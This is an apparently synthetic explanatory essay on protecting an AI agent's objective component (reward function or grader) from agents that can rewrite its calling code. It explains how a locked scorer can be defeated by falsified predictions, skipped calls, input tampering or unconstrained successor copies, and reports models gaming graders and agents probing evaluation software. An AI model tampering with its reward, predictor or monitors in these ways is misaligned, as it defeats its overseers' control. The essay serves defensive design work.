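# Protecting a fixed objective component when an agent can rewrite the code that calls it

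## The objective component and the code that calls it

Many AI systems contain an objective component, a part that assigns value to outcomes or to finished work. In a program that learns to play a game, this part is a reward function, which turns the state of the game into a number. In decision theory, it is a utility function. A language model that learns to write software usually has a grader, a program outside the model that scores the model's code, for instance by running tests on it.

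An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions towards some end, can get a high score by doing the task or by interfering with the scoring. The natural defence against interference is to lock the objective component by putting it in a file or a region of memory that the agent cannot write to. But a locked component still depends on its call path, the code that determines when the component runs, what input it gets and how the system uses its output. If the agent can rewrite that code, it is not obvious that the lock achieves anything. The problem needs both computer security's long experience with protected code in untrusted surroundings and AI safety's theory of agents that interfere with their own rewards.

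### Functions, callers and rings

A function is a named piece of code that other code, the caller, can run. The caller supplies inputs, called arguments, and the function uses them to compute a return value, which it passes back to the caller. Execution then resumes in the caller, just after the call. The order in which a program's instructions execute is its control flow, which is affected by calls, returns, loops and branches ("if this holds, do that").

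The caller controls everything about a call except the calculation itself. It determines whether the call happens, which arguments are passed, and whether the return value is used or discarded. Nothing inside the function can change this.

Memory holds both code, which is the instructions, and data, which is whatever the instructions operate on, such as sensor readings, settings or the weights of a neural network. Systems can often make code read-only, but much of the data must stay writable for the program to do anything useful. Every branch in the code tests some value, so whoever controls that value controls which instructions run next, even when the code is read-only.

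Processors also run each piece of code at a privilege level, often pictured as one of a set of concentric rings. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in ring 0, the innermost. Ordinary applications run in an outer ring, usually ring 3, and most operating systems use only these two. If an application tries to write to kernel memory, the processor stops it with a fault. Applications request services from the kernel through system calls, which can enter it only at predefined points. A designer could therefore put a scoring function in ring 0 and the rest of the agent in ring 3, where the agent's code could call the function but not rewrite it. The hardware does not ensure that the agent's code ever calls the function, and a 2012 argument about AI goals and protection rings is based on this gap.

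### A planning loop and four conditions

The loop below is about the simplest agent with an objective component. Its scoring rule comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021). In that paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid and should bring only the diamonds to a goal area.

```
function score(outcome):                      # UNALTERED
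    return diamonds in goal area - rocks in goal area

repeat:
    observation = read_sensors()
    for each plan in propose_plans(observation):
        outcome = predict(observation, plan)  # TRUE INPUT
        value[plan] = score(outcome)          # CALLED
    best = the plan with the highest value    # DECISIVE OUTPUT
    carry_out(first step of best)
```

The agent proposes plans, predicts where each would lead, has each prediction scored, and acts on the winner. (The planner that Everitt and colleagues write down is fuller. It adds up the score over all future time steps and averages over what might happen, but it has the same skeleton.) For the score to matter, four things must hold:

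1. The scoring code is unaltered. If `score` starts to add rocks instead of subtracting them, the rest of the loop will work flawlessly towards the wrong end.
2. The loop calls it. A loop that fills in `value[plan]` with a constant, or with a number left over from yesterday, runs perfectly well without `score`.
3. Its input is true. `score` gets a description of an outcome, which other code has put together from sensor readings and a prediction. If the description contains four diamonds and the goal area will contain none, `score` returns 4 all the same.
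4. Its output decides what happens. The loop could compute every value correctly and then choose a plan on some other basis.

Only the unaltered code is a property of the objective component itself. The other three conditions concern what lies around it. (Security engineers make a related set of demands on a reference monitor, a check on access that must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify.)

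Unlike the others, true input depends on the world outside the program. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function takes a concrete string of bits, so an engineer can test it on any input. The process that turns the state of the world into that string takes a whole world as its input, and nobody can test it on arbitrary worlds. A proof that `score` is correct therefore doesn't establish that the camera gives it accurate input.

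*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar list for the reward model, a neural network that learns from a user's feedback to predict which behaviour the user wants, and then supplies the rewards for training an agent. It names four things the agent might interfere with: the feedback, the observation the reward model works from, the code that implements the reward model, and the machine register that holds the reward. Tampering with the feedback or the code can change the scoring, tampering with the observation can make the input false, and tampering with the register can stop the output from having any effect. The list, which is not presented as complete, leaves out the call to the reward model. The call is easy to overlook because descriptions of a reward process tend to assume that the process runs.

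### Inside the agent or outside it

In the loop above, the agent consults its objective every time it acts. Classical planners work this way, and so does a design that Yann LeCun has proposed, which Meta AI describes in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. In LeCun's design, a hard-wired, immutable "intrinsic cost" module computes the agent's immediate discomfort, and the agent's ultimate goal is to keep that cost low over the long run. A trainable critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. So even though the objective is immutable, any plan that relies on the critic's forecasts depends on a component that can change.

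Today's language models have a different arrangement. During training, the model produces an answer, something outside the model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the methods by the source of the score. It can be a reward model fitted to human preferences, an AI judge, or a verifier such as a set of unit tests or a checker for mathematical answers. In the version with human preferences, training looks for the model π that maximises

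E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer, r the reward model, and the second term a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reward r appears in this formula and nowhere in the finished model. Once training stops, a user's prompt goes through the weights and an answer comes out, and no line of code calls r.

The four conditions still apply here, but to the trainer's loop. The trainer's program has to call an unaltered grader on the work the model actually did, and the result has to determine how the weights change (or, in a test, what score the developers read). Locking the grader can protect training and testing, but it cannot constrain a deployed model, because the deployed model does not use the grader.

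Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a model with reward generally will not make it aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, this strengthens the robot's computations about trash, because those were running at the time. The robot may later learn that the button exists but have no motive to press it. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which include widely used algorithms such as PPO.

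*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model follows a grader, using successive snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The difference between the two copies' behaviour tended to grow from early to late snapshots, while the same measure for pairs of authorities without a grader stayed near zero. In a separate example, a late snapshot was asked for a random odd number, found stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. *Training a misaligned reward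 seeker* describes a more extreme case, in which a model was trained on 80 environments that its developers knew to be hackable. It took misaligned actions to get reward but behaved well in evaluations without a clear grader.

This counts against confidently expecting that reward will stop mattering after training. It does not refute Turner's narrower claim about what models value for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. These models contain a learned belief about what graders reward, not the grader itself. That belief can be wrong, as it was by design in the experiment, and locking the real grader's code does not protect it.

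### Editing code and influencing data

What an agent can write to determines how many of the four conditions it can break. A code-editing agent can change the program that calls the objective component. One example is a software agent with write access to the script that launches its own tests. Another is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that, as Everitt and colleagues recount, can change any part of its own source code, including its reward function. Even if `score` is locked against such an agent, the agent can still delete the call, pass in an invented outcome or ignore the result by changing about one line of the loop.

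A data-influencing agent cannot change the code, but it can affect the data the program receives by moving things, writing files or sending messages. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there, so it stops driving. The scoring program is unchanged, but its input is false.

An agent can also alter the scoring rule by changing its parameters. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the rewards for each diamond and each rock are set by two numbers stored on tiles in the grid itself. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent can flip either number by standing on its tile. An agent that plans well and simply maximises reward will set both to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike, even though the formula that multiplies and adds never changes.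 A reward model is an extreme case because its code is generic arithmetic, and nearly everything that separates a high score from a low one is in its weights, which are data. So "unaltered" has to cover the parameters as well as the instructions.

The line between the two sorts of agent isn't fixed either. Some versions of Super Mario World have a bug that lets a player make the console execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which are normally just data. In 2018, Leike and colleagues thought that existing examples were somewhat contrived, and that the danger in practice might depend on how carefully developers followed good software design. Examples have since become less contrived. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that agents "can now act on the environments that evaluate them", and cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that agents probed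 evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution to their task.

### Reward gaming, reward tampering and input tampering

Leike and colleagues divide the ways an agent can get undeserved reward into reward gaming, where it exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their example of gaming comes from Atari games, where researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time, the agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score plummeted. All four conditions held in that experiment. The reward model scored play incorrectly, which a better reward model would fix. Preventing tampering requires stronger protection for the software and hardware that compute the reward, and for the feedback that trains the reward model.

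Everitt and colleagues write the reward an agent receives at time t as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function's parameters at that time. The reward the designers intended is R(S_t; Θ*). If Θ_t differs from Θ* because the designers made a mistake, the agent can game the reward function. If the agent caused the difference by breaking the conditions the designers relied on, it has tampered with the reward function.

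Input tampering leaves the reward function intact but falsifies its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent has four tiles in view and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area. A robot that turns its head also changes the relation between the world and its camera image, so Everitt and colleagues count only changes beyond the intended range of variation. They treat input tampering as a kind of reward tampering and also, somewhat awkwardly, as a special variety of gaming, since the agent fools an intact reward function. Classing it as tampering is more useful when the concern is protection, because the failure is in the supply of true input.

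Others use these terms more loosely. Anthropic uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter but not the spirit of a model's training. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for all such behaviour, and put reward tampering and rewriting tests in a separate "environment-level" class. Phan and colleagues use "reward gaming" broadly enough to include agents that break out of their test environment.

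Their benchmark contains a clear case of gaming in the narrow sense. An agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. Some agents open the file and submit the coordinates. The unaltered grader runs on a real submission with correct coordinates, and the score counts. Locking the grader would make no difference, because the scoring rule has no term for how the agent found the answer.

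## Why an unaltered objective can still lose its effect

A scoring rule can be exactly what its designers intended, sit in memory that the agent cannot write to, and run at every decision, while the agent still works towards something else. A compact argument for this comes from the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong in which Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a critique by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had suggested building advanced AI as a tool that, like Google Maps, shows plans to a user instead of carrying them out. His pseudocode constructs a utility function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the predictions and reports the best action. This is the planning loop of the previous section with a report as its last step.

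### Rings for an AI

A commenter called Strange7 suggested hardwiring such an AI to be naive about how easily it could manipulate its user, saying this seemed a good start, though it might not be enough for safety. Yudkowsky objected to the word "hardwiring", arguing that programmers either know how to write a function or they don't, and that no line of code has more force than any other. Strange7 replied that some code really is harder to modify than other code, and linked to an encyclopedia article on privilege ring 0.

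Yudkowsky then asked which ring would hold the part of the agent that chooses what to say to the user. Strange7 replied that this was almost every part of the AI that did not already exist. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was the problem with the ring architecture.

Strange7 was right about the hardware, which operating systems depend on. But a ring boundary has to separate identifiable pieces of code, and nearly the whole agent takes part in choosing what to say. Another commenter suggested putting the utility function in ring 0, input and output in ring 1, and action plans in ring 3. The barriers would then have to block bad self-modifications while allowing good ones. The reply to this comment contains the argument about U and Q.

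### Rewriting only the predictions

The reply puts the utility function U in ring 0 and the code that predicts consequences in ring 3. With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent predicts the consequences of each available action, has U score each prediction, and takes the action with the highest score.
2. Nobody can change U.
3. Somebody can change the prediction code. (The comment says "I", so this could be the agent itself, an intruder or a careless programmer.)
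4. U has no access to the world except through the predictions.
5. U scores some predictions higher than others.

The person with access to ring 3 writes a second utility function there, Q, which can be anything. New ring-3 code predicts the consequences of each action without bias, as before, and finds the action that scores highest under Q. It then gives U false predictions, in which that action leads to something U scores highly and every other action leads to something U scores as neutral or bad. The action therefore also scores highest under U, and the agent carries it out. The agent now maximises Q instead of U, although ring 0 is unchanged.

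The rocks-and-diamonds grid gives a worked case. Let U be the intended score, diamonds minus rocks in the goal area, and let Q simply count the rocks. The agent has three plans:

| Plan | What would really arrive | True U | True Q | Prediction passed to U | Score U returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 diamonds | 3 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| B | 2 diamonds, 1 rock | 1 | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| C | 4 rocks | −4 | 4 | 5 diamonds | 5 |

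The agent would choose plan A if the predictions were accurate, but the false ones lead it to choose C, whose actual outcome scores lowest of the three under U.

U scores every input in the table correctly, since five diamonds and no rocks really are worth 5. Of the four conditions for the score to matter, only true input fails. An engineer could compare ring 0 with the original, count the calls, confirm that the agent took the top-scoring plan, and find nothing wrong. The argument therefore goes further than the observation that an agent could delete the call to U, because the problem would remain even if a designer somehow made the call compulsory and its result binding.

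The rewritten agent also stays competent. The commenter who proposed the division into rings had worried about an AI that changes its input drivers and hallucinates its reward button being pressed all the time. Such an agent may stop perceiving its surroundings accurately. The Q-maximiser avoids this problem because its ring-3 code needs accurate predictions to find the best action for Q, so it falsifies only the copy of them that goes to U.

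### The short version: u(w(a))

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter described the agent as an algorithm that looks for the action a that maximizes u(w(a)), where u is the utility function and w is the world simulator. The commenter noted that "protecting u accomplishes nothing as w may be altered too".

The U and Q construction fits into this notation. Let a* be the action that maximises Q(w(a)), with w still honest. Pick any two descriptions of outcomes, g and b, such that u(g) > u(b). Now replace w with

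w′(a) = g if a = a*, and w′(a) = b otherwise.

The action that maximises u(w′(a)) is then a*, whatever Q was. This requires only that u(g) is greater than u(b), and some such pair must exist unless u gives everything the same score. Improving u therefore doesn't help, because a utility function that captured human values perfectly would be as easy to steer as one that counts diamonds.

Protecting u can still help, so "accomplishes nothing" is a little too strong. In the version of the grid where the agent can flip the value of a rock, locking that value would stop that particular failure. Protecting u also works against anyone who can reach u but not w. However, protecting u alone can't guarantee the choice of action.

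The formula also applies to training language models, where u is the grader and w is the code that collects the model's work. If the model can change how that code reports its work, a locked grader will still score the report, which may not match the work the model did.

Locking w as well would still leave the code that supplies its inputs, such as sensor readings, unprotected. It would also block useful changes to w along with harmful ones. Designers may want the utility function u to stay fixed forever, but they want the predictor w to improve as the agent learns about the world.

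### Testing the predictor

If the predictor has to change, it could perhaps be tested. The commenter who proposed the division into rings described an "is this real?" test that feeds into the utility function. The system would run test cases on the prediction or sensing module, and utility would drop steeply if the module failed them. An agent with a falsified predictor would then score badly on everything, so it would have a reason to keep its predictor accurate.

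The same commenter thought the check was too weak to be useful because it only requires w′ to agree with w on the test cases. A modification made with knowledge of those cases could leave their answers unchanged and make every other prediction serve Q. More tests would leave less room for this, but they take time and resources and make the agent less flexible, so the commenter expected a race between the tests and the modifications that evade them. The test cases might also be vulnerable to tampering.

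Comparing predictions with results looks more promising, but it requires a channel from the world to the checker that the agent cannot alter. The prediction for plan C was five diamonds, and a person inspecting the goal area would find four rocks. The agent's own record of the result comes through its sensing code, which is also outside ring 0 in the proposed design. The comparison also happens only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is a serious problem if the plan was irreversible.

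The thread also considers a rule that the AI may not alter its input and output drivers in any way that has a massively positive effect on utility. This would catch the hallucinated reward button. But an agent also gets a massive increase when it replaces a bad plan with a great one, which is what its designers built it to do. The commenter who raised this example took it to show how hard it is to write a restriction that still allows good changes. The U and Q case shows that it is also hard to catch all the bad ones. If the false prediction for plan C had been three diamonds instead of five, U would have returned 3, the same score as for the plan that was actually best, and a rule against suspicious gains would not have caught theQ change.

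### A small guard in ring 0

Strange7 argued that ring 0 should hold a "small, stupid, reliable subroutine" that stops the AI from modifying itself in ways that would make it unstable, or from giving itself access it should not have. Strange7 did not want the utility function there, because utility functions are hard to get right and any mistake in ring 0 code crashes the operating system.

Yudkowsky asked what this subroutine looked like, since anyone who knew it was small would surely know what was in it. Another participant thought Strange7 was plainly wrong but pointed out that this doesn't follow. Strange7 made the same point by analogy, saying that a person can know an adrenal gland is smaller than a kidney without being a surgeon. Yudkowsky maintained the narrower claim that someone who doesn't know how to write the subroutine doesn't know that it is small.

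Strange7 gave the routine two jobs, which are best judged separately. Preventing a program from expanding its access can be fairly simple, because the guard compares a request with a list of permissions, as kernels routinely do. But the change from U to Q needs no extra access, because it involves ring-3 code changing other ring-3 code, which the design allows so that the agent can learn. To block that change, the guard would have to distinguish an improved predictor from a corrupted one, and for that it would need an independent standard of correct prediction. Nobody in the exchange offered one. So Yudkowsky's doubt about the size of the routine seems justified for the job that matters here, though the original retort was not a proof.

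### Adding barriers

A commenter called Johnicholas tried to strengthen the case for rings. Suppose a button fires explosive bolts. With a lid over the button, a person must make two separate movements to fire them, so a single slip does no harm. If each movement is a mistake one time in a hundred, and mistakes are independent, both will be mistakes one time in ten thousand. Several barriers can be more reliable than any one of them, and rings might be an example.

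Yudkowsky accepted this but noted that the conclusion had become weaker. He considered it "wise and sane" to add features that delay, resist and report errors to a system one already believes to be structurally safe, but did not extend that judgment to relying on such features as the main guarantee. Strange7 replied that the weaker conclusion was the original one, since the first comment had only called the idea a good start.

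A lid over the button that fires a set of bolts protects well against slips, but it gives almost no protection against someone who intends to fire them, because that person will lift the lid and press the button. Barriers around an objective component would similarly reduce the damage from random faults, including random faults in the predictor. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one. That calculation is unreliable for an agent that is looking for a way through, since whatever gets it past one barrier may well get it past the next.

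A commenter called Shmi gave an example of a barrier stronger than the lid: a fuse that blows whenever a machine draws too much power. Software can't bypass it, though an accomplice could by attaching a thick wire around it. The fuse works because the current it responds to passes through it. No similar physical quantity distinguishes an honest prediction. Yudkowsky made a related point in his answer, saying that if designers can't describe in software what a safeguard should do, building it in hardware won't help them much.

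### Leaving the component behind

Yudkowsky added that anything able to affect the outside world can build copies of itself that lack the hardware constraints. The comment that introduced U and Q ends with a similar question about an AI that doesn't modify itself but writes a nearly identical AI on new hardware obtained from its environment.

A processor enforces its rings only on the programs it runs, so it cannot restrict a successor that the agent creates on another machine. If that successor lacks U, nobody needs to falsify predictions to get around U. The original agent can leave its locked component intact while the successor does the work. Preventing this requires restricting the whole agent by controlling what it can send out and which machines it can use, and a lock on U does not do this.

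A protected component can also fall out of use inside a single machine, without being attacked. RichardWein, who joined the thread later, observed that designers could make code unmodifiable by storing it in read-only memory, but could not guarantee that the AI would ever execute it. An advanced AI's behaviour would probably depend heavily on structures that develop over time, and it would not have to keep using the old ones.

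### Who would make the change?

The U and Q argument shows that someone with write access to the predictor can redirect the agent without touching its objective, if there is no other safeguard. The argument starts with a person who already prefers Q and includes no reason why the agent itself should prefer it.

In the simplest case, an agent that still has its accurate predictor would not install the false one. It predicts that it would afterwards fill the goal area with rocks, U scores that outcome at −4, and the agent rejects the change. The danger in this case comes from other sources, such as an intruder or a faulty learning process. But if the agent instead judges the change by the number U will return afterwards, which is 5, the change looks better than any plan that leaves the predictor alone. Which way an agent judges depends on its design, and researchers have tried to build agents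 with no reason to tamper.

Participants in the thread disagreed about what real software would do. They discussed a chess program with an added rule that it must rescue a threatened bishop before doing anything except getting its king out of check. Wei Dai asked why the program would not reason that it would win more often without the rule. A commenter called private_messaging asked why it would not then also delete the opponent's queen from its internal board, since that too would bring it closer to winning as the program defines it.

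Ordinary chess programs do neither, because they search over moves, and editing their own memory is not a move. The commenter who wrote u(w(a)) took a similar view of AI software in general, saying that it searches for the maximum of some mathematical functions and does not aim to put a particular number in a particular place in memory. That is a fair description of a planner that can only make moves on a board, but it is much less reassuring about an agent that ordinarily edits code, because the files it can edit may include its own predictor.

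Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) surveys the literature on "wireheading", a term borrowed from experiments that stimulate the brain's reward centre directly. It proposes several possible solutions but concludes that the problem was still unsolved for rational, self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity.

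## Three requirements: tamper-proof, always invoked, verifiable

A version of the U and Q problem arose in computer security forty years earlier. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Any of these users might be malicious, and a barrier around the machine does not stop someone with a legitimate account. James Anderson, reporting for a panel of specialists in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), therefore proposed putting the defence inside the system, in the form of a reference monitor.

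A reference here is any attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor compares each reference with a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson requires the mechanism that does the comparing to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

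### One failure for each requirement

Each requirement can fail while the other two hold. The `score` function from the diamonds grid is a single line that engineers can check completely, and the planning loop calls it for every plan. But if the file is writable, someone can still change the minus sign to a plus after the engineers have checked it.

Anderson gives an example of a check that works but doesn't always run. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output had to use the supervisor, the core of an operating system called GCOS III, and most of the supervisor ran with this check switched off, so nobody had to alter the register to get around it. Anderson argues that the supervisor was not an adequate check either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,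 too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it. The system therefore failed all three requirements.

A check can also be intact and always invoked but still wrong. Leike and colleagues' frozen Atari reward model, for example, rewarded worsening play. The mistake was in the model's weights, so reading its code would not have revealed it. Even in ordinary code, errors in a check tend to go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder explain in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that normal use does not exercise the improper paths, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if it is small.

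Verifiability, unlike the other two requirements, concerns what people can know about the mechanism. A supervisor with 300,000 instructions might contain no errors, but nobody could know that. Attacking it doesn't settle the matter either. Anderson notes that no known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, had yet failed to break in, and that a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

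### Complete mediation and the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority for every access to every object. It applies during startup, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as in normal running. The system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check is suspect, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A planning loop takes this shortcut when it reuses yesterday's score for a plan.

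If designers exempt a group of programs from the check, Anderson says, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. It often includes components that don't seem related to security, such as compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Anderson worried that a compiler could insert a trap door into a program whose source code was flawless. *Agenra* (2026) describes a reference monitor for language-model agents in which the functions that check each action carry mathematical proofs, but its users still have to trust the compiler and the software that runs the compiled code.

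The size of the trusted computing base depends on the guarantee. Guaranteeing that nobody has altered U requires trusting little more than the processor, the kernel and U itself. Guaranteeing that the agent does what U would rate highest also requires trusting the sensors, the predictor, the code that proposes plans and the code that picks one, because a fault in any of these can break the guarantee. The trusted computing base is then nearly the whole agent, as Strange7 conceded, and much of it has to change as the agent learns, so engineers can't analyse it just once.

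### The confused deputy

A caller can misuse a trusted program without altering or bypassing it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to any file in its own directory, so that it could record statistics there. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

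The operating system had applied its rule correctly, since the compiler did have permission to write there. Hardy doesn't blame the compiler's code either, because it was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. He argues that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. A user with no right to write to the billing records could therefore use the compiler's permission to do so.

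An objective component with an untrusted caller is in much the same position. Suppose the agent's motors respond only to U's ranking of the plans. The prediction code in ring 3 then has no authority to choose an action, but it writes the descriptions that U ranks. It can get plan C carried out on U's authority by entering five diamonds next to that plan.

Hardy's remedy, the capability, carries over less well. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing records would have no token for them. This solves the compiler's problem of whose authority applied, but the problem for U is whether a description is true. A token could show that a prediction came from the agent's predictor, but that doesn't help if somebody has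 rewritten the predictor.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. In the ring design, only untrusted data is available to U, so some influence is unavoidable.

A grader that scores finished work has an advantage over a planner, which has to score outcomes that don't exist yet. The grader can fetch the work from where it is stored instead of relying on a report about it.

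Fetching the work is not enough if the grader is a language model, because the work can contain text that steers it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a model that scores CVs for a recruiter, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model.

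David C passes on a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. The rule is sensible for a model that reads email. But a grader that followed it while reading an agent's work would have no more control over the score than the agent does, and a grader needs more control than the agent to be useful.

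### What makes a call unavoidable

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as an impenetrable wall around an object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard checks people, and the wall leaves them no other way to reach the object. Similarly, a program that doesn't go through the file monitor can't get the file.

This suggests an argument about which objective components a designer can force an agent to use:

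1. An agent that can rewrite the calling code can remove any call from it.
2. The call is therefore reliable only if something the agent cannot rewrite withholds some result until the check has run.
3. Withholding the result matters only if the agent needs it for the activity that the designers want to control, and cannot get it any other way.
4. So, against such an agent, "always invoked" is enforceable only for a check that controls something the agent needs.

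If an agent can't rewrite the caller, the first premise fails. Designers can then build the check into the caller's own code, as an inlined monitor does, or restrict the order in which the caller's instructions run, as control-flow integrity does. Anderson relied on a similar restriction, judging that the machines of the day could support a secure database query system if users could only make queries, but were inadequate if users could write general programs.

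When an agent can rewrite the caller, a designer can quickly apply the argument by supposing that the check never runs and seeing what happens. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless something grants it. If the designer has followed that principle, an agent that skips the check should gain nothing.

If a weight update requires a reward from the grader, the model can't be updated unless the grader runs, provided the model can't write to its own weights or to the trainer's program. But a model doesn't need an update to answer a prompt, and one that acts to avoid being changed would lose nothing by going unscored. The requirement therefore can't ensure that the model undergoes training, and it doesn't constrain what the model does between updates.

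When developers publish only the scores a grader returns, an agent trying to do well on the test has to submit its work to the grader. This works only if the agent can't write to the results file, because otherwise it could enter a score itself and bypass the grader. As with training, this arrangement controls only the published score, so it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting somebody's files during the test.

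**A utility function inside a planner.** If the utility function U never runs, the planner can still choose an action by Q, by habit or at random, and move the motors. U controls nothing that the planner needs to act. Locking U more securely doesn't change this, and neither does moving it into an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. RichardWein's point that an AI may never execute read-only code follows from this argument.

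The argument passes all three tests, provided that it specifies both what the agent needs and what the agent needs it for. It also implies that a designer would have to add a restriction to the planner so that the motors accept a command only if code outside the agent's reach has scored and approved the plan. *Kairos* (2026) uses this kind of arrangement for language-model agents. Its monitor sits at the boundary where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, which is the agent's only channel to the outside. A monitor placed where the agent calls its tools could check only the actions that the agent declares.

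In the planning loop, the agent uses U to compare plans and carries out the best one. A gate at the motors, however, could use U to reject any plan that scores below some threshold, but it couldn't establish that a plan is the best available, because the agent decides which plans to submit. In the diamonds grid, an agent could submit plans B and C, with accurate predictions for both, and leave out plan A. B would score higher than C, and the agent would bring in two diamonds and a rock when it could have brought in three diamonds.

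### Which conditions the monitor covers

Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor directly cover two of the four conditions for a score to matter, that the code is unaltered and that it is called. They don't require the output to be decisive, but the output of a monitor that controls access to a file is automatically decisive, because a program whose request fails doesn't get the file. An objective component's output is decisive only where the component controls access in the same way.

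Verifiability provides grounds for believing that the four conditions hold, but is not one of them. It requires a statement of what the check is supposed to do. Irvine (1999), in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, points out that the concept does not determine whether a policy is appropriate, and complains that system developers too often receive only the word "security" as a requirement. For files, the list of permissions supplies the missing detail. A designer who wants to reward "good work" usually has nothing comparable, so it may be impossible to verify that even a very small scoring function does what it is supposed to do.

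The reference monitor concept doesn't require input to be true. For files this is mostly harmless, because a request to write to a file isn't a claim that could be false. A user's identity can be false, but Anderson places identification outside the concept, which assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times. A prediction of five diamonds is a claim about the world, and it can be false even when the request that carries it is well formed and comes from the right place.

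Monitors for language-model agents have the same gap. *Agenra* describes a monitor that follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address because the directory is compromised. *Kairos* acknowledges that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data behind it came from, which its monitor can only approximate, and on the user's intent, which the monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block will therefore sometimes stop legitimate work or let an attack through. *Kairos* holds some actions back and decides on them later, which gives the monitor more time to gather information, but the monitor still depends on what it can observe.

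## Control-flow integrity and its assumptions

An agent that can't rewrite the code that calls its objective component may still be able to make that code run in an unintended order. Programs written in languages such as C often contain memory errors. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. If that is an address the program is about to jump to, whoever supplied the data chooses where execution goes next. The agent can then make the program jump just past the call to `score` without changing the code.

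Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, proposed a defence (CFI) that forces a program to follow a control-flow graph made before it runs. The graph maps all the jumps, calls and returns that the program may make. It can come from analysing the source code or machine code, from watching earlier runs, or from a policy written by hand. Abadi and colleagues derived theirs from the machine code.

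### Labels and checks

Most instructions that transfer control have their destination written into them. A direct call to `score` always goes to `score`, so a verifier can check it against the graph once, before the program starts. Computed transfers are harder to check because the program works out the destination as it runs, usually by reading an address from memory. They include calls through function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function, and returns, which go back to whatever address the call left in memory.

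CFI puts a label, an arbitrary bit pattern, at every legitimate destination of a computed transfer, and a check just before each such transfer. The check compares the bits at the target address with the expected label. If they differ, the program stops.

Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `sort2`, which sorts two lists by calling a general routine, `sort`, twice. The first call passes along `lt` ("less than") as the rule for comparing items, and the second passes `gt` ("greater than"):

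```
sort2(a, b):
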